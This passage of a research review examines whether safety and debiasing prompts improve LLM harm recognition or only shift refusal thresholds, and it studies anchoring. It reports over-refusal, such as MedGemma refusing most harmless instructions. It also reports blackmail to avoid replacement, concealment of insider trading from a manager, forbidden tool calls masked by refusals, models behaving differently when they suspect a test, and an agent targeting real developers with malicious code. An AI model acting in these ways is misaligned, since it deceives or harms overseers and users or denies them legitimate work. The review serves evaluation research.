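Gupta and Tanwisuth left the condition without a system prompt out of these statistical tests. The results therefore show the effect of replacing one kind of prompt with another, which may differ from the effect of adding a safety prompt where there was none.

The commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, because running them was expensive. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all 13 models were harmful, so a single request could change the hit rate under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points. Across all 13 models on those 28 requests, prompt family still had a larger effect on the threshold (0.215) than on discrimination (0.060), as it did in the ten open models on all 850 requests (0.360 and 0.063). The evidence is therefore fairly solid for the open models but much weaker for any particular commercial model.

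A more serious problem is that the analysis counts safe partial help and clarifying questions as non-refusals. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour's dog and the model offers advice on resolving disputes with neighbours, it has recognised the harm, but the response counts as a miss. If a prompt turns some outright refusals into responses like this, the hit rate in the example above might drop from 80% to 70% while false alarms stay at 10%. Measured d′ would then fall from 2.12 to 1.81, even though the model recognises harm as well as before.

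This could explain why the Clarify and Evidence prompts had lower d′ than the Answer prompts, since both tell the model to ask when something important is missing. Clarifying questions made up 47.4% of responses under the Clarify prompts, compared with 32.3% under the others. The automated labels are also unreliable here. A human rater classed 27 of 105 responses as safe help, and the automated labels agreed on only five of those 27. Barmina and colleagues counted partial refusals as refusals and still found a threshold shift, so the scoring rule probably does not explain the whole pattern.

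The result also depends on which harmless requests a test includes. If a prompt makes a model more sensitive to words such as "kill", the model will seem to discriminate better when only the harmful requests contain such words, but worse on *XSTest*, where harmless requests contain them by design. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared ordinary user questions with XSTest's harmless requests and found that many defences had the most trouble with the sensitive wording. The effect of two prompt-based defences on wrongful refusals also varied greatly between models and datasets.

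### Prompts that may have done more than lower the threshold

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) report results that fit a pure threshold shift less well in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They wrote 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm, and paired each with a harmless version of similar length and structure. They then gave the 17 worst-behaving models reminders to be a responsible AI and not to generate harmful content.

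Violations of medical ethics fell from 90.1% to 84.6% on average, while refusals of harmless instructions did not change significantly overall. This looks like a small gain in discrimination, but the two rates do not give a proper d′ because they were scored by different criteria. A response counted as a violation if it breached any principle of medical ethics, but as a wrongful refusal only if the model explicitly refused. The models also reacted very differently, with wrongful refusals rising in nine and falling in seven, so the test could easily have missed a small general increase.

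Wrongful refusals rose from 7.0% to 96.3% in MedGemma 4B, a small medical model. Yet all 17 models committed violations in at least 71.9% of the harmful cases. MedGemma seems to have become worse at telling harmful instructions from acceptable ones, which a lower threshold for refusing would not cause by itself.

The best candidate for a real improvement in discrimination comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). In its tests, the harm in a request becomes apparent only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. Safety improved in all three models tested when a system prompt asked them to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals also rose, from 2.3% to 13.3%, but the improvement on harmful requests seems larger than a lower threshold for refusing would explain.

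The harmful and harmless requests came from different sets, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, this prompt could plausibly improve discrimination when others do not, because it tells the model to do a specific task that it might otherwise skip. That task produces evidence about the request, which a reminder to be responsible does not.

### How well the theory fits language models

All these calculations assume that a change which only makes a model readier to give one answer will shift c and leave d′ the same. Laubrock (2026) tested this assumption in *Represented but misread* by asking models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Some prompts stated what share of the texts came from an AI. A higher stated share should make a model readier to answer "AI", but it gives no information about any particular text.

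The assumption held approximately. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, the threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. However, d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Gupta and Tanwisuth found differences in d′ of about 0.2 between prompt families, which is not much larger. They averaged over 13 models, so random changes would partly cancel out, but a difference of about 0.2 in a single model would mean little.

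The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three models' confidence in their answers to factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. In all three, the spread for right answers clearly differed from the spread for wrong ones. If refusals work the same way, a pure threshold shift would change the calculated d′.

z(H) might rise by only 0.6 for every 1.0 that z(FA) rises, which is within the range Cacioli found. If false alarms rose from 10% to 24% as before, hits would then rise from 80% to only 88%, and calculated d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.89. In that case, the standard formula would understate discrimination under any prompt that lowers the threshold, and the steady d′ in the PsychoSafe test would hide a small improvement. One pair of rates per prompt isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. That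 would require a graded measure, such as the model's probability of refusing each request, to trace how hits and false alarms vary together.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that thresholds move easily in language models while discrimination hardly moves whatever one does, though its experiments did not use safety prompts. The researchers asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a certain tool in a certain situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They used a rule to calculate how much each action would help, so they could measure how closely a model's answers followed the evidence and how much evidence it needed before it said yes.

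Within model families, discrimination generally improved with size. The threshold for refusing was less predictable. Of two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small, one was biased toward refusing and the other toward complying.

Dong and colleagues then changed the threshold in four models. They added a fixed vector to each model's internal states, which made it more inclined to say yes, and trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model. The threshold moved toward acting in all four. Discrimination did not change significantly, although in two of the models the data could not rule out a meaningful change. When the researchers instead trained the models on correct answers, discrimination improved in all four and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, though the gain did not carry over to other tests. This shows that discrimination can change and that this kind of measurement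 can detect it.

They also found that a threshold can include a preference for a particular word. In 16 models, they compared the usual question with reversed versions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means the model should act. In four models, the apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for answering "No". The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers allowed for this preference. A safety prompt could likewise lower c by making a stock refusal phrase more likely, without otherwise making the model more cautious.

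### Why a lower threshold does not exclude deliberation

These results count against the idea that safety prompts work mainly by helping models recognise harm, and they fit a 2024 finding that safety prompts shift a model's internal representations of queries toward refusal. But safety prompts could still change how a model reasons about what to do with a request, even if its judgment of how harmful the request is stays the same. For example, a model told that a harmful answer could have severe consequences might reason that it should refuse borderline requests.

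Such a model would be doing what signal detection theory recommends. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable it is for a harmful request divided by how probable it is for a harmless one. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a model should refuse when:

- Likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (share of harmless requests ÷ share of harmful requests)

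If the two distributions have equal spread, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e raised to the power c × d′. In the worked example, the safety prompt lowers it from 1.60 to 0.48, a factor of 3.3. This adjustment is right if the model's reasoning leads it to treat missing a harmful request as 3.3 times as bad as it had assumed. It is also right if the odds that a request is harmful are 3.3 times as high. Cacioli notes that changing the payoffs is a classic way to shift the threshold in experiments on people. But a model that had merely learned to refuse more often after the word "safety" could produce the same hits and false alarms.

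Laubrock's experiment gives some idea of how models handle this kind of information. An ideal observer using the stated share of AI texts would shift its log-odds by the same amount for every text. Models with only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, shifted by 6 to 51% of that amount. After the further training that turns them into assistants, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. In Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share before the AI share roughly halved the shift, although the information was the same. This looks more like a learned reaction to certain sentences than a calculation. However, the models answered without writing out any reasoning, and might do better if they wrote it out.

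A model can have a low d′ even when its internal states represent the relevant difference. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on models' internal states, and these separated human from AI texts well even where the models' own answers were near or below chance. Similarly, a model could represent the harm in a request without that information affecting whether it refuses. A safety prompt that leaves d′ unchanged has not improved discrimination in the model's refusals, but it may still have changed what the model represents.

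An experimenter could look for evidence that a model weighs consequences by varying how much damage a harmful answer could do. If it does, a safety prompt should make it much more cautious about requests involving explosives than about requests for help with a minor prank, whereas a general preference for refusal would lower both thresholds by a similar amount. The test would need harmless requests that resemble each kind, so that the experimenter could calculate d′ and c separately for serious and minor harms.

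## Whether the content of a safety prompt matters

Besides varying the harm that an answer could do, an experimenter can keep the case fixed and vary the prompt. If a safety prompt changes how a model deliberates, its effect should depend on what the prompt means, so a neutral text of the same length should not have the same effect. Drug trials similarly use placebos because patients may improve after taking a pill, whatever it contains.

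### Control prompts

Apart from its content, a debiasing prompt makes the input longer, sounds official and shows that someone cares about the outcome. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) proposes a two-step test to separate the effects of these features from the effect of the content. A prompt must first do better than no prompt, and then better than a placebo with the same format but without the relevant content. If it passes only the first step, İşcan attributes the gain to the prompt's form.

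İşcan tested small models that were retrying programming tasks they had failed. One prompt contained information about typical errors, and a placebo prompt kept the same structure but left that information out. The models passed the screening tests in 10 of 40 hard cases with the real prompt and in 12 with the placebo. Forty cases are too few to show that the two prompts work equally well, and the models were tiny by current standards. But without the placebo, a researcher could easily have attributed all ten successes to the error information.

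The bank could test its instruction about nationality with several controls:

| Text added to the loan file | What it controls for | Expected effect if the instruction changes deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of equal length on how long the bank keeps records | Length and official tone | None |
| An instruction to disregard hair colour, which the file does not list | Any mention of fairness | Little or none |
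| An instruction to treat nationality as an ordinary risk factor | The word "nationality" | No increase in approvals, perhaps a decrease |

The hair colour control is the hardest to interpret, because a model might sensibly conclude that a bank that objects to using hair colour in decisions would also object to using nationality.

Padding can also be a poor placebo if it looks out of place. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation and wording affect models' factual answers, matches lengths with artificial filler but acknowledges that the filler does not reproduce natural dialogue.

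### Facts, checklists and neutral text

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) included a neutral control in its tests of agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agents do office work such as approving payments or sharing customer records. Each task has one version where company records permit the action and one where they forbid it. Safety is the share of forbidden cases in which the agent does no harm, and completion is the share of permitted cases in which it finishes the job without harm. An agent that refused everything would score 1 on safety and 0 on completion.

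In the prompt experiment, three models worked on 29 tasks with different texts added. Some texts gave facts from the company's own records, without a verdict. Others were neutral records meant to match those facts in length and format.

| Added text | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Neutral records | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| General checklist | 0.954 | 0.816 |
| Checklist for the specific task | 0.931 | 0.810 |
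| Relevant facts | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Relevant facts and specific checklist | 0.977 | 0.856 |

Safety was 0.086 higher with the relevant facts than with the neutral records (confidence interval 0.029 to 0.149), so the content of the added text mattered for safety. Compared with no added text, the facts raised completion by 0.046, but the neutral records raised it by 0.052, so there is no reason to credit that gain to the content of the facts.

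Adding the specific checklist to the facts changed safety by 0.006, an amount indistinguishable from zero, and lowered completion by 0.058. Without the facts, each checklist was associated with higher safety and lower completion. A threshold shift would produce this pattern, but only the general checklist's safety gain was statistically reliable.

An agent that deliberated exactly as before would do better with better evidence, so the improvement does not show that the facts made the agents deliberate better. Zhao and Lin add that facts can cue the agent to make particular checks. In one of their tasks, a supervisor asks for approval of a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a recent notice has lowered it to 50,000. An agent that finds the notice in its prompt learns the new limit, and that limits matter here and can change. A notice about another department's limit would be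 a useful control, because it would suggest checking the limit without giving the one that applies to this payment.

Checklists may do more to make agents look things up than to make them act on what they find. With the specific checklist, the agents had enough evidence to recognise that they shouldn't proceed in 11 of the 12 harmful runs, whereas with the neutral records, 12 of the 20 harmful runs contained no visible check. This is weak evidence, because language models labelled the failures and two of them agreed on the type of failure only about 70% of the time.

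Most of the improvement also came from one model, Seed 2.1 Turbo, whose safety rose from 0.707 to 0.966 with the facts. GPT 6 Luna could not improve because it already had no harmful runs. For Seed 2.1 Turbo, the neutral text was about 12% shorter than the facts, so it did not fully control for length.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin kept the request and the system prompt the same and changed only the record that determined whether the action was allowed. Six models completed 89.5% of the permitted tasks and did harm in 3.8% of the forbidden ones. Changing irrelevant names, identifiers and the order of records lowered the rate of success in both versions by only about one percentage point. The agents' behaviour thus followed the relevant facts. When the researchers removed the deciding record, agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the record ruled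 it out.

This experiment did not vary a safety prompt, but its design could be used to test one. A prompt that improves deliberation should reduce harmful actions when permission is absent or unclear, without affecting permitted work.

### Reversing the reason for an action

Another way to test whether content matters is to change the situation so that the prompt's purpose calls for the opposite action. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with a prompt that, in some runs, gave a fictional trading agent called Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. Alpha has traded on inside information, and a manager asks whether it had any. Concealing the information preserved the gains from the trade in one version of the scenario and forfeited them in the other. Shkolnikov measured how strongly two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, preferred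 the answer that conceals it.

A model that pursued the stated objective would conceal more in the first version and less in the second. Instead, the objective increased concealment in both:

| Model | Increase when concealment preserved the gains | Increase when concealment forfeited the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 12 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Qwen | 9 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

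These figures are for positively worded questions, but the increase appeared with every wording tested. One explanation is that talk of profit makes a model act like a dishonest trader, whether or not dishonesty is profitable.

The payoff may still have had some influence, since the increase was smaller when concealment lowered the payoff. Suppose the objective has a fixed effect, plus an amount that is added when concealment raises the payoff and subtracted when it lowers the payoff. The fixed effect would then be 7.5 points for Gemma and 6.5 for Qwen, and the added or subtracted amount would be 4.5 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Qwen.

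Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the models fell below the required standard on checks of whether they had represented the payoff correctly. If a model had not represented concealment as costing money, that cost could not have changed its answer. The result is therefore more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence of how these models reason.

Other parts of the study show that content can have large effects. The preference for concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip. Explicitly telling Alpha to hide the source raised the preference by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with a prompt that gave only a motive for hiding it. Models may therefore respond to a prompt's meaning mainly by following its instructions, and reason much less from the goals it describes.

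Researchers could test a safety prompt with the same kind of reversal. Suppose the prompt tells a model to protect users from physical harm, and a user asks how to stop heavy bleeding. Refusing would defeat the prompt's purpose. If the prompt makes refusals more common in this case too, it encourages refusal regardless of whether refusing protects the user.

### A request to reconsider

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested a prompt that supplied no new facts. Four models received descriptions of companies that had done better after adopting AI or while using it. The evidence was always too weak to show that AI was the cause. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another change at the company that could explain the improvement.

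When the prompt asked for an academic analysis of causal relationships, 91.7 to 100% of responses were cautious, compared with 6.7 to 18.3% when it asked for management advice. Most of the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, where the user asked for help with a proposal or an explanation, one response in 200 was cautious.

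Okumura then repeated the management requests and followed each answer with a single sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Depending on the model, the share of cautious responses rose from 6.7–18.3% to 73.3–100%. The sentence did not mention any particular flaw in the evidence, so the models must already have been able to find the flaws but apparently did not do so when the user wanted a recommendation.

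A safety prompt that worked in this way would change the model's deliberation, even though the model had learned nothing new.

However, Okumura did not test a plain request to think again, so the mention of causes may not have been necessary. The experiment used one wording, in Japanese, and the models could see their earlier answers. A more serious problem here is that caution was the right response in every scenario, so a model that objected to all causal claims after the request would have scored perfectly. Adding a well-run randomised trial to the scenarios would show whether the models had become better judges of evidence or only more reluctant to accept it.

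### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

If a prompt's meaning matters more than its wording, a paraphrase should work about as well as the original. Zhao and Lin reworded requests and system prompts for 24 tasks and found no significant differences. However, they used only one new wording of each kind, and most comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a change of five percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth used three paraphrases for every combination of prompt family and clarity, so their findings on refusal thresholds do not depend on a single wording.

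Averages can hide effects of wording. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared harmful requests that named a software tool with requests that described only the goal. In five of six models, naming the tool had no significant effect. In GPT-5.2, it made forbidden actions more common in pharmaceutical, financial and infrastructure tasks but less common in personnel tasks. Shkolnikov's result about the manager's knowledge also depended heavily on wording. In Gemma, the effect was 59 points with positively worded questions and 8 with negatively worded ones.

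Even if a prompt has the same effect when paraphrased, it may not change deliberation, because any sentence about safety might make a model more cautious. The experimenter also needs to compare prompts that use the same words but have different meanings. The bank could compare "disregard nationality but not income" with "disregard income but not nationality". Since the two instructions contain the same words, any difference in their effects would have to come from the order of the words and what they mean together.

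### Safe text and safe actions

A model can write a refusal and still carry out the harmful request through a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models on tasks involving sensitive data, such as patient records and passwords. Their safety prompt instructed the models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. With this prompt, the share of harmful requests that led to no forbidden tool call rose in all six models, including from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

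Even with this prompt, models made a forbidden call and then refused in their final text in 219 cases, about 5% of the runs. An evaluation of the final text alone would have counted these cases as safe. Some models may have retrieved the data and then decided not to share it, which is still a failure if they had no right to retrieve it.

The prompt seems to have worked mainly by stopping the models from using tools at all. GPT-5.2 made no tool calls in 22% of runs without the prompt and in 67% with it. Among runs with tool calls, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. This second comparison may somewhat understate the prompt's effect, because the runs in which GPT-5.2 still used tools probably included the most persuasive harmful requests.

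Making no calls was also a correct response to these requests. To tell good judgment from a general avoidance of calls, we would need to know whether the prompt also stopped models from doing permitted work. The benchmark includes legitimate requests, but it scores them on whether the model made forbidden calls, not on whether it completed the task.

A safety score can be misleading without this information. For example, when a prompt encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because it used tools less despite the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the drop in tool use.

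### Instructions and the suspicion of a test

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested models as agents with access to email in fictional companies, and some models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Directly prohibiting such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test than when it treated the situation as real.

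Those models are now old, but the second finding has become more important. An instruction not to blackmail anyone would be strange in an ordinary office, so a model might infer that it is being tested for blackmail. That inference could change its behaviour even if the instruction itself has little effect. A neutral paragraph doesn't control for this because it doesn't hint at a test.

Suspicion of being tested now seems to affect what some models do fairly often. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

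OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models behaved worse where they more often suspected a test. As Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports, the researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The models heeded the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases.

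The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it measured whether they respected warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. These groups of attempts may have differed in other ways, and the test situations only approximately matched real ones. Still, a safety prompt could plausibly change behaviour by telling the model what is being tested.

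Believing that everything is part of a test can also make a model reckless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that tried to get two real software developers to accept malicious code during an exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent wrote in its reasoning that the website it was using was probably real, but it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

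An experimenter could separate the effect of suspecting a test from the effect of the safety instruction by running four conditions: no added text, the instruction, a statement that this is a test, and both together. If the statement alone changes behaviour as much as the instruction does, suspicion could explain the instruction's effect. The comparison is less useful if the model already suspects a test in almost every run, because the statement then adds little. Reasoning traces may not reveal the suspicion either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI had expected.

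A better comparison would add the safety prompt to a random sample of real tasks, where models suspect a test much less often. A bank could do this with its own loan files, as long as a loan officer made the final decisions.

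## What debiasing prompts do to numerical anchors and social stereotypes

A debiasing prompt is narrower than a general reminder to be safe, because it is only meant to stop one cue from changing the answer. Numerical anchors are a good test of whether it works, since an experimenter can choose the number and calculate how far an estimate moves toward it. This is much harder to do with a cue such as nationality.

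### Measuring the pull of a number

One test question is how much water avocado growers use worldwide each year. The true figure is about 6.9 billion cubic metres. Before asking the model for an estimate, the experimenter asks it whether the figure is higher or lower than 10.85 billion or, in other runs, 3.65 billion. The model has anchored if its estimates are consistently higher after the high number than after the low one.

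The item comes from SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put them to 11 models, in most cases 100 times for each version. For the 60 questions that begin with a comparison, they use an index from psychology:

- Anchor index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

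An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' averages ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B.

The other 40 questions include a number unrelated to the subject. For example, a model reads that there are 939 socks in a drawer and then estimates the number of trees in the Amazon. The researchers compare the answers with and without the unrelated number. Random numbers had less effect on the stronger models. GPT-4o anchored on 13% of these questions, compared with 37% of the questions that began with a comparison. The measure doesn't distinguish direction, so a model whose estimates consistently moved away from 939 would also count as anchored.

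Anchoring also affects newer models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on management decisions with answers on a fixed scale. Anchors moved the answers of all seven in the expected direction, by 11 to 20% of the scale on average.

Following an anchor is sometimes reasonable. In SynAnchors, the comparison numbers lie between half and twice the true value, so a model that knew nothing about avocados would probably improve its estimate by staying close to them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that anchoring depends heavily on what the model knows. The median index of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was exactly 0 on familiar facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, and the paper acknowledges that using it may be rational.

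*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents the same numbers either as output from an unrelated random number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source, and calculates an index for each presentation. A good debiasing prompt should lower the first index and leave the second unchanged, just as the bank's instruction should remove the effect of nationality without weakening the effect of income. If both indices fall, the model now relies less on any number in the prompt.

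The cleanest anchors are numbers with no bearing on the question. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the prompt gave the total of two dice before describing a shoplifting case, and changing the total changed the average sentence the model proposed.

### Removing an anchor or pushing against it

An instruction to ignore a number could remove its influence. It could also leave that influence in place and add a push in some other direction, like a counterweight. These invented estimates for the avocado question, in billions of cubic metres, show the difference:

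| | No anchor | After 3.65 | After 10.85 | Anchor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.42 |
| Instruction removes the anchor's influence | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Instruction lowers every estimate by 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.42 |
| Instruction pushes estimates 2.0 away from the anchor | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | −0.14 |

All three instructions bring the estimate after the high anchor back to 6.0, so they would score equally well on a test that used only high anchors. The instruction that lowers every estimate resembles a threshold shift and leaves the anchor's effect unchanged. The instruction that pushes estimates away from the anchor overcorrects, because the model now gives a higher estimate after the low anchor than after the high one. If a bank's model overcorrected in this way, it would start to favour foreign applicants over otherwise identical domestic ones.

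Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so they would record the overcorrection as 0.14, which looks like weak ordinary anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* used signed scores, which avoid this problem, and found a reversal in another bias, the framing effect. People tend to avoid risk when a choice describes gains and to accept it when the same choice describes losses. The models moved the opposite way, by about a third of the scale on average. The paper's hypothesis is that training models to give rational answers has pushed them past neutrality. If so, prompts can probably overcorrect too.

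### What has reduced anchoring

None of the remedies that Huang and colleagues tried was a plain instruction to ignore the number, but some came close. They tested them on two small models. The table gives the share of questions on which each model anchored:

| Addition | Llama 3.1 8B, comparison | Llama 3.1 8B, random number | Qwen2.5 7B, comparison | Qwen2.5 7B, random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
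| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Request for a better answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Own criteria first, then a new answer | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

The instruction to think carefully did not help. Background facts sometimes made matters worse, possibly because they can contain other numbers. In the paper's example, the background facts for a question about plastic waste include the number of households in the UK.

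Only the last remedy clearly reduced anchoring on the comparison questions. It told the model to work out how it would have answered without a reference value, let it reason briefly, and then asked for a new estimate. The request for a better answer is a rough control because it also gave the model a second attempt. That request barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse, so the improvement probably came from the last remedy's instructions.

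Still, about three quarters of the anchor's original effect remained. The average index fell from 0.39 to 0.31 in Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Qwen. The models may have averaged the anchor with their own estimates. Huang and colleagues describe the remedy for anchoring as dilution, which is closer to offsetting the anchor's effect than to removing it.

The same procedure didn't help with random numbers, and in Qwen it seemed to do harm. The procedure warns against an "initial reference value", and a model may not recognise a number of socks as such a value. But the test also counts consistent changes in either direction, so some of the apparent harm may be unrelated to anchoring.

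Two other results suggest that awareness of an anchor isn't enough to prevent anchoring. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, naming the psychological experiment in the prompt did not reduce anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt lowered the anchoring score by only 0.015. The average score was 0.163, so the reduction, if real, is about a tenth of the effect.

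### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Tracing the anchor number through the model would show more directly whether a debiasing prompt removes the anchor's influence or offsets it. Huang and colleagues tried this with activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran a question normally, then again with random noise added to the tokens for the anchor and other key words. In further runs, they restored one internal state at a time and measured how closely the model's answer probabilities returned to their original values.

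Restoring the anchor's internal states helped only in the layers before the middle of the model, and usually no more than restoring the states for the subject of the question. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow. But they traced only ten questions, and the effect could be limited to early layers for another reason. Once later tokens have taken information from the anchor, restoring its internal state does nothing, even if that information still affects the estimate at the last token.

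Owusu and colleagues traced the pathways between tokens and layers in more detail. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options each. In one, the right answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine introduces the anchor. The control version replaces the anchor with a string of Xs that has the same number of tokens, so the two prompts differ in little else.

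The researchers then compared the model's score for the correct answer with its score for the anchor. Introducing the anchor raised its score relative to the correct answer's in all four models, two Qwen and two Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the low anchor lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options and the high anchor raised it by 20%.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers ranked the model's components, such as attention heads, and separately ranked the connections between components. They kept the top-ranked parts as they were in the control run, replaced everything else with activity from the anchored run, and measured how much of the difference between the two runs this recovered. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method recovered 92 to 97% with connections, while the corresponding method for components recovered 60 to 71%.

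It would therefore be hard to remove anchoring by switching off a few "biased" components, because the same component can pass on both the anchor and information the model needs. But some of the advantage of choosing among connections probably comes from there being far more connections than components, which allows a more precise selection.

Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and the connections selected for low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Location varied more between models. Anchoring depended mainly on early layers in Llama but on middle and late layers in Qwen, which is another reason to doubt that anchoring is shallow in general. Training a base model to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most.

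Neither study added a debiasing prompt, but the method of Owusu and colleagues could test one. The test would rerun the anchored and control versions, both with an instruction to ignore the number. If the instruction removes the anchor's influence, the difference between the two runs should shrink along the connections that normally carry that influence. If the instruction instead adds an opposing influence, the difference should remain along those connections, and activity elsewhere should offset its effect on the answer.

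A simpler measure of the anchor's contribution could mislead. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, divided prompts into four parts, deleted them in every possible combination, and calculated how much the anchor added to the log-probability of each answer from 0 to 100%. In GPT-Neo 125M, a very small and old model, a high anchor often raised the average answer even though its measured contribution was lower than a low anchor's. The contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, so it reflects whether the anchor makes percentages more likely in general, not whether it makes nearby percentages more likely than distant ones. A debiasing prompt could therefore lower it without reducing anchoring.

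### An instruction that backfired

An instruction that helps with one bias can make others worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias. Anchoring is one of 30 types in the judgment family. In one item from that family, the model plays a manager who reads that a competitor's product recently failed, then estimates how likely a product launch is to fail. The debiasing instruction told the model to think carefully, base its decision only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and consider all options fairly.

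With this instruction, accuracy on judgment biases fell by 4.4 percentage points on average. It rose by 6.6 points for framing but fell by 21.0 points for hyperbolic discounting (the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards) and by 19.6 points for the disposition effect (the tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long). The paper suggests that the instruction interfered with rules of thumb that were sound in these cases. It doesn't list anchoring among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most, so the result is not evidence that telling a model to ignore an anchor backfires.

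The scoring may also exaggerate the damage. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's answer without the biasing information. In the published examples, only the debiased condition contains the instruction. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of failure both with and without the news about the competitor. If the instruction lowers both estimates to 40%, the news still has no effect, but the 40% counts as an error because it is compared with the original 60%. Varying both the cue and the prompt, as in the bank's test with two versions of the loan file, would avoid this problem.

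Two apparent successes are open to similar doubts. The tendency to choose the first option on a list improved by 40.5 points on the paper's measure. But in the published example, the debiased version also reorders the options, which could by itself change how often the model picks the first one. Accuracy on questions about social groups improved by 5.9 points with an instruction to answer "Unknown" when unsure. But the text did not give enough information to answer the scored questions, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "Unknown" would also have improved.

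The most useful part of *CogBias* for future tests is a set of matched prompts. The researchers first trained a classifier to distinguish the models' internal states with and without a debiasing instruction. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate, even in the earliest layers, where a model has done little processing. The researchers concluded that it was detecting the instruction and had learned nothing about bias.

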